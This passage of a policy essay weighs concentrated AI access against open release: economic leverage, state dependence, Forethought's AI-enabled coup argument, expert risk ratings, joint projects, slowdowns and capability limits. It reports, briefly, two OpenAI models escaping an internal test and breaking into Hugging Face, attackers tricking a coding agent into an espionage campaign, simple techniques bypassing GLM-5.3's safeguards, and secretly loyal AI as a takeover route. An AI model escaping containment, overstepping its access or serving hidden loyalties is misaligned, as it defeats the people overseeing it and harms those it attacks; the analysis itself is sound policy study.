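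Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open-weight models are both more capable as a hedge and more politically exposed than people usually assume. That seems right. They recommend combining these models with negotiated guarantees of access and shared regional computing.

### The objection that open release helps attackers

The main objection to open release is that it gives attackers the same independence as everyone else. The developer can no longer monitor or ban users, and UK AISI points out that anyone with the weights can often train away the model's refusals. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but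 the two governments' experience with Kimi K3 is consistent with their findings.

Attackers have begun to use such tools. According to Axios, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

Supporters of open release reply that defenders need independence even more. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The think tank ORF Middle East argues from this case that, for most countries and companies, defences built on open-weight models may be the only realistic option for now. It points out that the most cyber-capable American models go to a few hundred approved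 organisations, and that nobody drawing up such a list can know who will be attacked next.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Papadatos has the stronger argument about hospitals. Hugging Face has expert engineers who could use a model during an attack, but an organisation that takes months to install updates gains little from a free model and faces better-equipped attackers.

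The reply is stronger for defenders who have the skill and lack only permission, such as a competent security team in a country that is not on any American list. For them, an open-weight model may be the only modern tool available. A developer can serve both groups better by giving defenders the model before publishing the weights, roughly as Z.ai did in August, provided the delay is long enough for slower organisations to receive the fixes.

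## What holders of exclusive access could do to others

When open-weight models trail the leader by months, nobody else can match its best system during that time. In the extreme case, which researchers call exclusive access, one person or a small group can use AI far more capable than anyone else's. A modest lead is enough to charge high prices, but seizing a government would require AI much better than any that exists in 2026, so there is little evidence that it could happen.

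### Economic leverage

The most a customer will pay for the best model depends on what the next best one could do. Suppose a law firm saves $1,000 a day with the best model, or $900 a day with an open-weight model that costs $50 a day to run. The open-weight model leaves the firm $850 better off, so the firm will pay at most $150 a day for the best one. A security team might also gain $1,000 a day from the best model but nothing from the open-weight one, because that model misses the flaws that matter. The team will therefore pay up to $1,000 a day. A company that controls access to the best model can charge the most where a small difference in ability decides the outcome.

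There is little sign of such pricing so far. Anthropic now charges about a third of its original price for its restricted cybersecurity model, although it still decides who may buy it. Customers may become easier to exploit once they depend on one supplier. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* points out that switching may be expensive for a customer that has built its data, workflows, security procedures and staff skills around one company's products. Several competing models may also run on the same company's cloud.

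A developer could also sell a head start. A bank with a better trading model profits partly because other banks lack it, so it might pay extra for the developer to refuse them access. Some companies got this kind of head start through early access to Mythos and GPT-5.6. The developers gave security as the reason, and it is unclear whether those companies took any business from companies without early access.

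The clearest cases involve developers that compete with their own customers. Anthropic and OpenAI both sell coding tools, and each has withdrawn models from a rival coding tool that relied on them. Such a developer can put a customer at a disadvantage without raising prices.

Academic researchers without industrial-scale compute can still study smaller models, but they may be unable to reproduce or challenge developers' claims about frontier systems. Even METR, working inside Anthropic, could not publish most of its best evidence. Free cloud credits help universities, but they may also steer research towards topics that suit the donor's platform. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* treats this as a risk but does not measure how often it happens.

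Access can become very unequal even if a developer refuses no one. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* warns that if only the largest institutions can afford the most capable agents, AI could compound the advantages those institutions already have. When results depend on running thousands of agents at once, a small firm and a large one with accounts at the same developer can get very different results.

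### States that depend on foreign models

Woodward and Rogoyski, of the University of Surrey, argue that access to frontier models is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that a foreign government can revoke that access. As an example of what attackers can already do, they describe an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state had tricked the company's coding agent into targeting about thirty organisations. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the agent's findings because it sometimes invented them.

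AI models have improved quickly at cyberattacks. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company network, at about £65 an attempt. Eighteen months earlier, the best ones had made almost no progress on it. The newer models' attacks were fairly easy to detect.

Defenders gain from the same abilities. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in the database software SQLite that only attackers had known about, and maintainers fixed it before anyone exploited it. IBM found that breaches cost over $2 million less on average at organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security. Those organisations may also have been better run in other ways, so AI probably doesn't account for the whole difference. But if attackers use frontier models and a country's defenders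 can't, the defenders are likely to fall behind.

The June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that a government can cut off its allies' access to such models without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that a government can also restore access selectively and ask for something in return. The United Arab Emirates, for example, accepted limits on its technology cooperation with China as part of its AI partnership with the United States. Attackers face fewer constraints because they can use open-weight models or abuse ordinary commercial accounts.

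Satellite navigation offers a precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, even though most of Europe was allied with the United States. After the June shutdown, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight.

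A national frontier model is much harder to build than a national satellite system. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that the largest runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A country that pays for one such model must pay several times as much a year later to keep up. It also needs power stations, experienced researchers and imported chips. The European Union plans four or five centres with about 100,000 chips each, while SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 alone has some 550,000.

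National programmes often replace one form of dependence with another. About 70% of the projects that the Center for a New American Security tracks have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. A government that moves its work from an American cloud to a national data centre may still rely on American chips and export licences. No country other than the United States and China is credibly on course to build frontier models on its own.

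Woodward and Rogoyski think countries can achieve several more modest things:

| What a country can build | What it protects against | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Its own data centres, running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | A foreign government or supplier withdrawing access | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| Legal control over its data and the power to audit AI systems | Foreign access to sensitive information | Modest, mainly legal and administrative |
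| Open-weight models adapted to its languages and priorities | Developers that neglect small markets | Less than $10 million per model |
| Staff who can test, adapt and run models | Inability to judge or use what is available | Tens of millions of dollars a year |

Such systems can sort security alerts, decide which patches are most urgent and review code, which is much of a defender's daily work. Woodward and Rogoyski regard this as a minimum level of defence that falls short of parity with attackers, because attackers' models keep improving.

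There is a strong case that countries are dependent, but a much weaker one that this has harmed their security. The June suspension lasted less than three weeks, and customers could still use somewhat older models. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves describe the danger as a possible future one, since most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings, such as unpatched systems and default passwords, that a country can fix without a frontier model. The danger would be greater if a government cut off access for a year while its own agencies kept using models that could find flaws no other model could. American developers would probably object to losing foreign revenue, but the prospect of that loss did not prevent the June order.

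### From exclusive access to political power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in their report for Forethought that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They describe three sources of danger: AI systems that openly obey one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access. The argument about exclusive access has four premises:

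1. AI surpasses the best human experts in fields that matter for gaining power, such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattacks.
2. One project gets far ahead of the others, because automated research widens its lead, rising costs drive rivals out, or a government merges the projects.
3. A few executives or officials control how that project's strongest systems are used.
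4. Those people can do without the employees, officials and soldiers whose cooperation they would once have needed.

Without the fourth premise, exclusive access would give a leader excellent advice and tools, but many people could still refuse an order. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains why their cooperation matters by citing the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Singh argues that a military coup succeeds when members of the armed forces come to expect it to, because few of them want to fight on the losing side. A minority can therefore win if the majority stays passive.

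A group that seizes power still has to run the country. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that faced such widespread discontent that it eventually returned power to a more democratic system. Rulers with sufficiently capable AI might be able to replace people who stop cooperating.

Forethought describes two general ways people could use AI to seize power. In one, a small group controls enough automated military force that it no longer needs soldiers' consent. In the other, an elected leader stays within the political system and gradually removes the limits that courts, the legislature and election officials impose. Political scientists call this second route an executive coup, and Davidson considers Venezuela the best example of the whole process.

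The gradual route requires less from AI and seems more plausible. A leader with much better political and legal advice than the opposition would have an advantage even if the army had no AI in it. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely experience military coups. Elected leaders have more often weakened the checks on their own power. They still have to win over supporters, and obedient AI systems could carry out policies that many officials would resist.

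None of the four premises fully holds in late 2026. Several developers compete at the frontier, and their models still depend on people for much of their work. But the premises are closely linked. If AI surpasses experts at AI research, the leading project is more likely to pull ahead and to replace its own staff. Multiplying separate estimates of the four probabilities will therefore probably understate the chance that all four hold.

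*What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, the Cognitive Revolution's description of a podcast with Davidson, gives about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years, which is best treated as one researcher's judgement. For four premises to have a 10% chance of all being true, each needs a chance of about 56% on average, assuming the ones before it are true, which would be a fairly confident view of such uncertain events. But the 10% also covers coups through openly obedient or secretly loyal AI, so exclusive access need not account for all of it.

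### How many AI workers a developer could run

Forethought supports its first premise partly with numbers. It estimates that by 2030 an AI company could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a system as capable as a person, provided the system is as efficient as a human brain. Estimates of the computing needed to match a brain run from 10^13 to 10^17 operations per second. Each copy could also work all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times the 1,800 that an average American works. Forethought arrives at the equivalent of 5 million to 50 billion workers:

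workers = 5 × total compute ÷ compute per copy

Both ends of that range imply a company with about 10^23 operations per second. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so OpenAI had about 3.5 × 10^21. The same formula gives these results:

| Operations per second to match one person | OpenAI's compute, end of 2025 | Forethought's company, 2030 |
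|---|---|---|
| 10^17 | 170,000 workers | 5 million workers |
| 10^15 | 17 million | 500 million |
| 10^13 | 1.7 billion | 50 billion |

OpenAI would need about 29 times its 2025 compute to reach the level in the right-hand column. That would take about three and a half years if its compute grew 2.6-fold a year, the recent growth rate of compute worldwide. Forethought's assumption about hardware is therefore reasonable, though a company that still served customers could not devote all its chips to one purpose.

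Other estimates fall within this range. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) concluded in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* that OpenAI had enough compute for tens of millions of digital workers, but only on a narrow set of tasks. Epoch AI describes this as a speculative back-of-the-envelope calculation. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use only 6% of its compute to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed. That would equal the thinking of 50 million people who never slept. The forecast assumes very fast progress in algorithms over the coming year.

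The uncertainty about the number of AI workers matters because Forethought claims that such a company could direct far more labour to military research, cyber offence and strategic planning than the whole world does today. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. Fifty billion AI workers would outnumber them 2,500 to one, but 5 million would be only a quarter as many. With 5 million, the claim holds only if those fields employ few people or if each AI is much more productive than a person, both of which Forethought expects.

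The number of copies of a model matters less if none of them can do the whole job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 researchers there gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from their own work. None of the models met the researchers' standard for an employee. A leader who relied on such models would need people to direct them and correct their mistakes, and those people could refuse.

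### When rulers and firms no longer need people's work

Citizens could also lose influence gradually, without a coup. Governments depend on people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and companies depend on them to produce things. Those in power therefore have a reason to listen when people strike, resign or refuse to cooperate. According to Forethought, about half of world output, roughly $50 trillion a year, goes to human labour. If much of that income went to the owners of AI instead, a government could raise its revenue from a few companies and would have less economic reason to care whether everyone else prospered.

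Forethought compares this with the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil or mineral income tend to become less accountable to their citizens. It cites a 2015 review by the political scientist Michael Ross, who found the best evidence for petroleum, which tends to help authoritarian governments last longer and to increase some kinds of corruption. Norway became rich from oil and remained a democracy, and researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to promote dictatorship.

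This research is better evidence about autocracies than about established democracies, because oil seems mainly to help rulers who already face few checks. AI income also differs from oil income, because an oil-rich government can sell almost all its oil abroad, while AI companies need many customers at home who can afford to pay. That gives both the companies and the government some interest in other people's prosperity, at least while those people provide most of the revenue.

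The comparison with oil-rich states could also understate the danger. An oil-rich ruler still needs police, soldiers and officials, but sufficiently advanced AI might do their jobs. A ruler with such AI might no longer need to tax citizens or employ them.

Past automation gives mixed evidence about whether firms would stop needing workers. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* cites studies of industrial robots in three countries. Robots reduced employment and wages in the American areas most exposed to them. In Germany they displaced manufacturing jobs, but total local employment did not fall as much because people found work in services. In Japan cheaper robots increased employment because firms expanded production. These robots did a narrow range of tasks and left many others to people, so the studies can't show what would happen if AI could do nearly every task.

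Human work could lose its value even if everyone had access to the best AI. Exclusive access would make the loss worse, because people without jobs would also lack the tools to start competing businesses, examine official decisions or organise opposition. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that handing decisions to AI does not by itself permanently disempower anyone, because people may still have the right to reverse those decisions, other systems they can use, and institutions that can change who or what makes the decisions.

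### How 272 experts rated centralised power

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* measured how seriously experts take this group of harms. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions in several rounds and can revise their ratings after seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons. Of the 272 experts recruited from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

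Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each of the 24 risks. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy or privacy.

| Measure | Result for centralised power |
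|---|---|
| Average severity if nobody adds new safeguards | 3.47 out of 5, fourth highest of 24 |
| Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 without new safeguards | 18% (95% confidence interval 12–25%) |
| The same chance with practical, cost-effective safeguards | 11% |
| Experts who named it among their top three concerns | 23.5%, second highest |

Participants gave structural reasons for expecting the risk to persist. One called it "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk" because the organisations that develop AI are often the best placed to profit from it. The researchers connect these answers to the argument that people may have less influence through strikes, product choices and votes as economies and governments need them less.

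The 18% estimate covers more than coups and dictatorships, because the category also includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. The $100 billion threshold is only about 0.1% of a year's world output, so a peaceful but more unequal economy could reach it. The five highest average scores lie between 3.44 and 3.49, so their order in the ranking reflects only small differences.

The ratings may also be higher because of who took part. People who study a risk are often more worried about it than others, and only 20% of the invited experts whose responses the researchers could track completed the survey. The researchers acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record do. But the experts gave their ratings before governments first restricted access to AI models in 2026, and those restrictions might have made some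 of them more concerned.

### What could slow or prevent these harms

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), give a reason to expect AI's effects to arrive more slowly than its capabilities. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between how well AI performs on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones.

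That difference weakens the coup argument in particular. An AI system can use a proof checker to find out immediately whether its proof is valid, but a political strategy may take months to fail, and whoever devised it may never learn why. So an AI system that proves famous conjectures could still give poor advice on winning over a legislature.

Project Glasswing, in which Mythos found flaws much faster than maintainers could repair them, offers some support for Kapoor and colleagues' view of organisations, but it also supports a reply. An attacker with exclusive access has to reorganise only itself, while thousands of potential victims have to change how they work to be safe. If the attacker is an AI company, it may already have made most of those changes itself. Slow adoption is therefore good protection against harms that require a whole society to replace its workers or soldiers, but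 it can make cyberattacks worse. This conclusion fits Kapoor and colleagues' own recommendations, in which they urge institutional reform and call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

Rival developers are probably the best protection at present. If one company turned its strongest model against a government or a competitor, the victim could get help from another company. Forethought agrees that a single leading project would be much more dangerous than several. With several, institutions could use AI from different companies to monitor each other, and each company would have a commercial reason to share its best models.

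This protection depends on the rivals staying close in capability. It would also come too late if a government had never bought a second company's models or trained anyone to use them. Having several equally capable companies does not prevent a head of state from misusing AI that all of them supply.

Courts can stop an abuse early, as a judge temporarily did in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. But they are slower than many uses of AI, and the June export controls ended before any court had ruled on them. Courts also rely on other people to enforce their decisions. A leader carrying out an executive coup often begins by appointing loyal judges, and would have less need to obey the rest if officials or AI systems followed the leader's orders regardless of court rulings. Courts are therefore more useful against a company's pricing or a single unlawful order than against someone who has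 already replaced the people who enforce the law.

Physical limits give everyone else time to respond. A holder of exclusive access can design a weapon quickly, but still needs materials, factories and tests to make it work. Its data centres are large and immobile, and they need constant electricity. Woodward and Rogoyski put the capital cost of a one-gigawatt site at nearly $40 billion, and the power and cooling equipment takes years to obtain. A government that discovered a threat could cut off the power or seize the building.

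Forethought replies that AI could eventually automate factories as well as research, so that a company with a large industrial base could build up military force much faster than governments expect. Someone might also take control of systems that a military already operates, and past coups have succeeded with only a small part of the armed forces. These possibilities depend on robots that can replace human workers and soldiers, and on armies adopting them widely. Until then, anyone who wants to take power by force needs soldiers to cooperate, and soldiers in established democracies have very rarely done so.

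## Whether fewer hands are safer

Exclusive access is dangerous because too few people hold the strongest AI, but many people who study AI worry at least as much about it spreading too widely. Some would limit dangerous abilities to a few supervised companies, and others would merge frontier development into a single project backed by governments.

### The case for fewer hands

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (harmful in some ways). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

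His main example is "easy nukes". An atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He imagines that anyone could instead set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Governments could hardly get rid of glass and metal, and a few people would use the method even if they suffered greatly for it. Even if only one person in ten million would do so, a tool that a billion people could use unobserved would be available to about 100 such people.

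Bostrom hypothesises that technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing what almost everyone condemns, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation means harm at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population, or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

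One of his suggestions for biology closely resembles hosted access to AI. Governments could leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored providers, who would make DNA to order, instead of letting anyone buy a synthesis machine.

A simple calculation shows why the number of holders matters. If each of *n* holders has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is:

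1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 1%, an invented figure, the annual risk is 1% with one holder, 4.9% with five, 39% with 50 and over 99% with 500. Cutting the number of holders from 500 to five therefore lowers the risk by about 94 percentage points, and cutting it from five to one lowers it by only about four more.

Regulators can also watch a handful of companies more closely than hundreds. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments could concentrate on five to ten of the world's largest firms. Many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while the nuclear-related goods that governments jointly control each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. In July 2026, Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, proposed an industry-funded standards body, under federal oversight, to test models before release, according to Axios'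 *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Such a body could test models much more thoroughly if they came from five developers rather than five hundred.

Fewer competitors should also mean less pressure to rush. A developer that spends three more months on testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Rushing matters more if the systems are hard to control. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports.

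Finally, a government can guard one site better than many companies can guard theirs. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company met even the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a hostile state would take intrusive vetting, bans on personal devices and perhaps windowless workrooms. Companies are unlikely to accept these measures unless the government imposes them on their competitors too.

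Bostrom's own example weakens the case for keeping AI in fewer hands. The physicist who discovers the easy method can't keep it secret, because spies steal it and scientists abroad find it themselves. Frontier AI has spread in a similar way, with open-weight models trailing by months. Restricting access at the leading companies can give defenders time, but lasting protection would require stopping everyone else from catching up. That is far more ambitious and needs the surveillance and global governance that make many readers uneasy about Bostrom's paper.

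Bostrom concludes that his analysis gives a "pro tanto" reason for stronger surveillance and policing, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), questions whether technology is making such scenarios more likely and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

### The case for more hands

The weakest assumption in the calculation above is that each holder is equally likely to do harm, however many there are. A sole holder has more to gain from seizing power and faces nobody with comparable tools. If being alone raised that holder's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 6%, five holders at 1% each would be safer. Nobody knows the true figures, but the argument for going from five holders to one fails if the remaining one becomes about five times as dangerous.

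Rivals also have the expertise and the motive to expose one another's mistakes. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note by Rose Hadshar and colleagues, points out that merging all the projects would leave fewer outsiders able to detect a model with secret loyalties. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can.) Competitors may publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, or sell safer products if customers can tell the difference.

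Konwinski extends the argument to researchers outside the companies. He defines safety as "error correction" and argues that medicine and aviation became safer because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. Shortly before he wrote his July essay, Anthropic drew criticism for a policy that could silently degrade its model's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski's main objection was that the company thought the decision was its to make.

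The example also supports him in another way. Users could object only because they learned of the policy, and a secret project would have fewer users who could find out. Belfield, who favours a joint project, acknowledges that secrecy has distorted decisions before. During the Cold War, it contributed to American fears of a "bomber gap" and a "missile gap", and to Soviet fears of falling behind on biological weapons.

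But correcting errors works best when each error is survivable. Investigators can study a plane crash and make the next plane safer, but they may get no second chance if someone uses a model to start a pandemic. Outside researchers can also find faults through supervised access from the developer, without everyone having the weights. Konwinski's argument is therefore much stronger against secrecy than against restricting the most dangerous functions.

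Spreading capability across several firms also protects against accidents and well-meant bad decisions. When Anthropic had to shut off its two strongest models in June 2026, its customers could go to OpenAI. If there had been a single project, its customers would have had only older or weaker models to fall back on.

### One joint project or several competitors

Forethought's 2024 note compares how a single Western AI project and several separate ones would affect racing, concentration of power and security. A single project would end the race between Western companies, though teams inside it might still compete, and regulation could also slow separate companies.

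The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips could give the United States a larger lead, which it could use to pause before building superintelligence. China might respond by merging its own projects or trying harder to steal the American model. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically difficult to stop.

Merging AI projects could make theft of model weights either less or more likely. If three projects each have an independent 10% chance of having their weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 27%. A single project would be safer if its own risk were below 27%, which government protection might well achieve. But it would be the most valuable target in the world, so attackers would try harder to break in. A very large project could also have more buildings and staff to protect than the smaller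 ones combined.

Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and leading companies. His model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies paid different shares of the cost and received different levels of access and technology. He expected the largest training runs might eventually cost hundreds of billions of dollars, more than almost any company could raise. Allies could also contribute what the United States lacks, such as Dutch lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories.

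He ranks this partnership against private companies and a purely American project on seven properties. It comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding races and avoiding misuse. It comes second on security and last on feasibility. The ranks are his judgements, and they don't show how far apart the options are. The table combines his reasoning with Forethought's.

| Risk | Several companies | One US project | One allied project |
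|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing past safety problems | Raised by competition, lowered by regulation | Lower at home, but rival states may race | Lower if the allies have a clear lead |
| Theft of the model | More targets with weaker protection | Best protection, most tempting target | Strong protection, but more countries involved |
| Misuse of power | Lowered by rivals | Highest | Lower if allies can object or leave |
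| Loss of access for outsiders | Lowered by competition for customers | High unless the project chooses to sell | Depends on the agreement |
| Conflict with other states | Moderate | Highest | Lower, because a surprise attack is harder to hide |

The allied project's advantages depend heavily on what the allies can stop. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions and only inform or consult the others, who could complain or withdraw. He contrasts this with the Manhattan Project, whose funding the US government hid from Congress and even the vice president. Allies who paid for an AI project would at least know about it. But withdrawing wouldn't undo misuse that had already happened, and an ally that had closed its own projects would have little to go back to. The June 2026 order gives allied governments a reason to demand stronger rights than Belfield expects them to get.

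Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tries to provide such rights through a project modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. Nine founding countries would ban large training runs outside the project. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States would therefore need the support of at least five of the other eight founders for a major decision, but it could block any decision by itself. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches in the data centres, and each country would hold part of the encrypted weights.

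These physical safeguards are more convincing than the voting rules, since a government can ignore a vote more easily than it can run a model with missing weights. The note concedes that the kill switches are also the part Washington is least likely to accept. The project's main attraction is a temporary monopoly that would let it slow down, even for a few months, during an intelligence explosion. The author has since become more hesitant, partly because he now gives more weight to the possibility that the explosion will be fairly muted, which would make the monopoly less valuable.

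Some people would nationalise the existing developers instead. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes turning both companies into government agencies that produce AI as a public good. Belfield considered nationalisation very unlikely. The government would have to pay trillions of dollars or fight over expropriation in court, and in recent decades it has had little practice running large industries.

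Hadshar and colleagues say the overall effect of centralising is very unclear, but their best guess is that it would be harmful because it concentrates power. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many other researchers do. Someone who puts it at 50% could accept their analysis of power and still want a single project, if it would be more cautious. They also suggest a compromise in which a central project would do only the initial training and safety tests, then supply nearly state-of-the-art models to competing companies, which would adapt and sell them. That would preserve competition for customers, though a government that controlled the central project could still decide which companies to supply.

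### The argument over slowing down

In July 2026, employees of frontier developers organised a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that AI companies might be close to automating their research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that they wanted Washington's help with a plan to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the developers' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Every developer might prefer a slower race, but each gains by continuing whether or not the others stop. Concentration makes a slowdown more practical because an agreement is easier to reach and check with five developers than with fifty.

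A slowdown could also make concentration worse. Critics quoted by NPR feared that it would consolidate the leading companies' power just as others were trying to catch up (Allyn, 2026, *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*). Scott (2026, *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*) adds that a slowdown could make a few companies indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules.

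Whether this objection is right depends on who has to slow down. If only the leaders stop, a six-month pause gives open-weight developers most of the time they need to match the leaders' public models. If everyone stops, the leaders keep their position and their customers. The leaders could also gain if only releases were paused, because they could keep improving models for their own use while the public thought the race had slowed.

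On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, September 2026). US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that safety justified its ban on competitive bidding. But competitors may legally reach the same decision independently, so the subscribers would need stronger evidence of an agreement than executives' public statements.

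Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering safety talks. Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Each position makes sense for a different kind of work. A developer can publish a test method, or promise to stop at a certain point, without anyone's permission, but it takes a much larger legal risk if it agrees with competitors on when they will all stop. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems the better first step, because an exemption could also protect talks about prices or customers if Congress drafted it badly.

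### The proposed capability limits

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed evolving limits on how far AI may surpass people in capability. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, developers would have to show that their safeguards work before crossing each limit. The limits could loosen as confidence in the safeguards grew. Altman and Brockman also wrote that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, so they were not asking for a single project.

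Eight days earlier, Pachocki had suggested perplexity as a measure. It reflects how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text after its first stage of training. Researchers usually work with its logarithm, called loss, and a lower loss means better predictions. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5's loss on OpenAI's unpublished code was about 0.99, and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 is roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 2.7 equally likely fragments.

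Perplexity has an advantage over counting chips because it also reflects better algorithms. Publishing it had a downside for OpenAI, since competitors can see from the figures where the company stands, as Pachocki acknowledges in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which it learns to reason and carry out tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's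 capability index. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its model much stronger. Each company also tests on its own private code, so a loss of 0.8 at OpenAI may not be equivalent to a loss of 0.8 at Anthropic.

The first objection is enough to rule out using loss alone. Developers could fix the problem of different codebases by having an outside body test every model on the same secret material. According to The Rupture Brief, neither OpenAI essay provides for outside checks, while Kaplan suggests placing evaluators inside the companies.

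A well-measured limit might reduce concentration at first, because the leader would have to wait there while followers caught up. But the developers with the largest safety teams would probably be the first to prove that their safeguards were adequate, and they could then move ahead while the others waited for approval. Published criteria and a common test would matter as much to smaller developers as where the limit is set.

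### The facts in dispute

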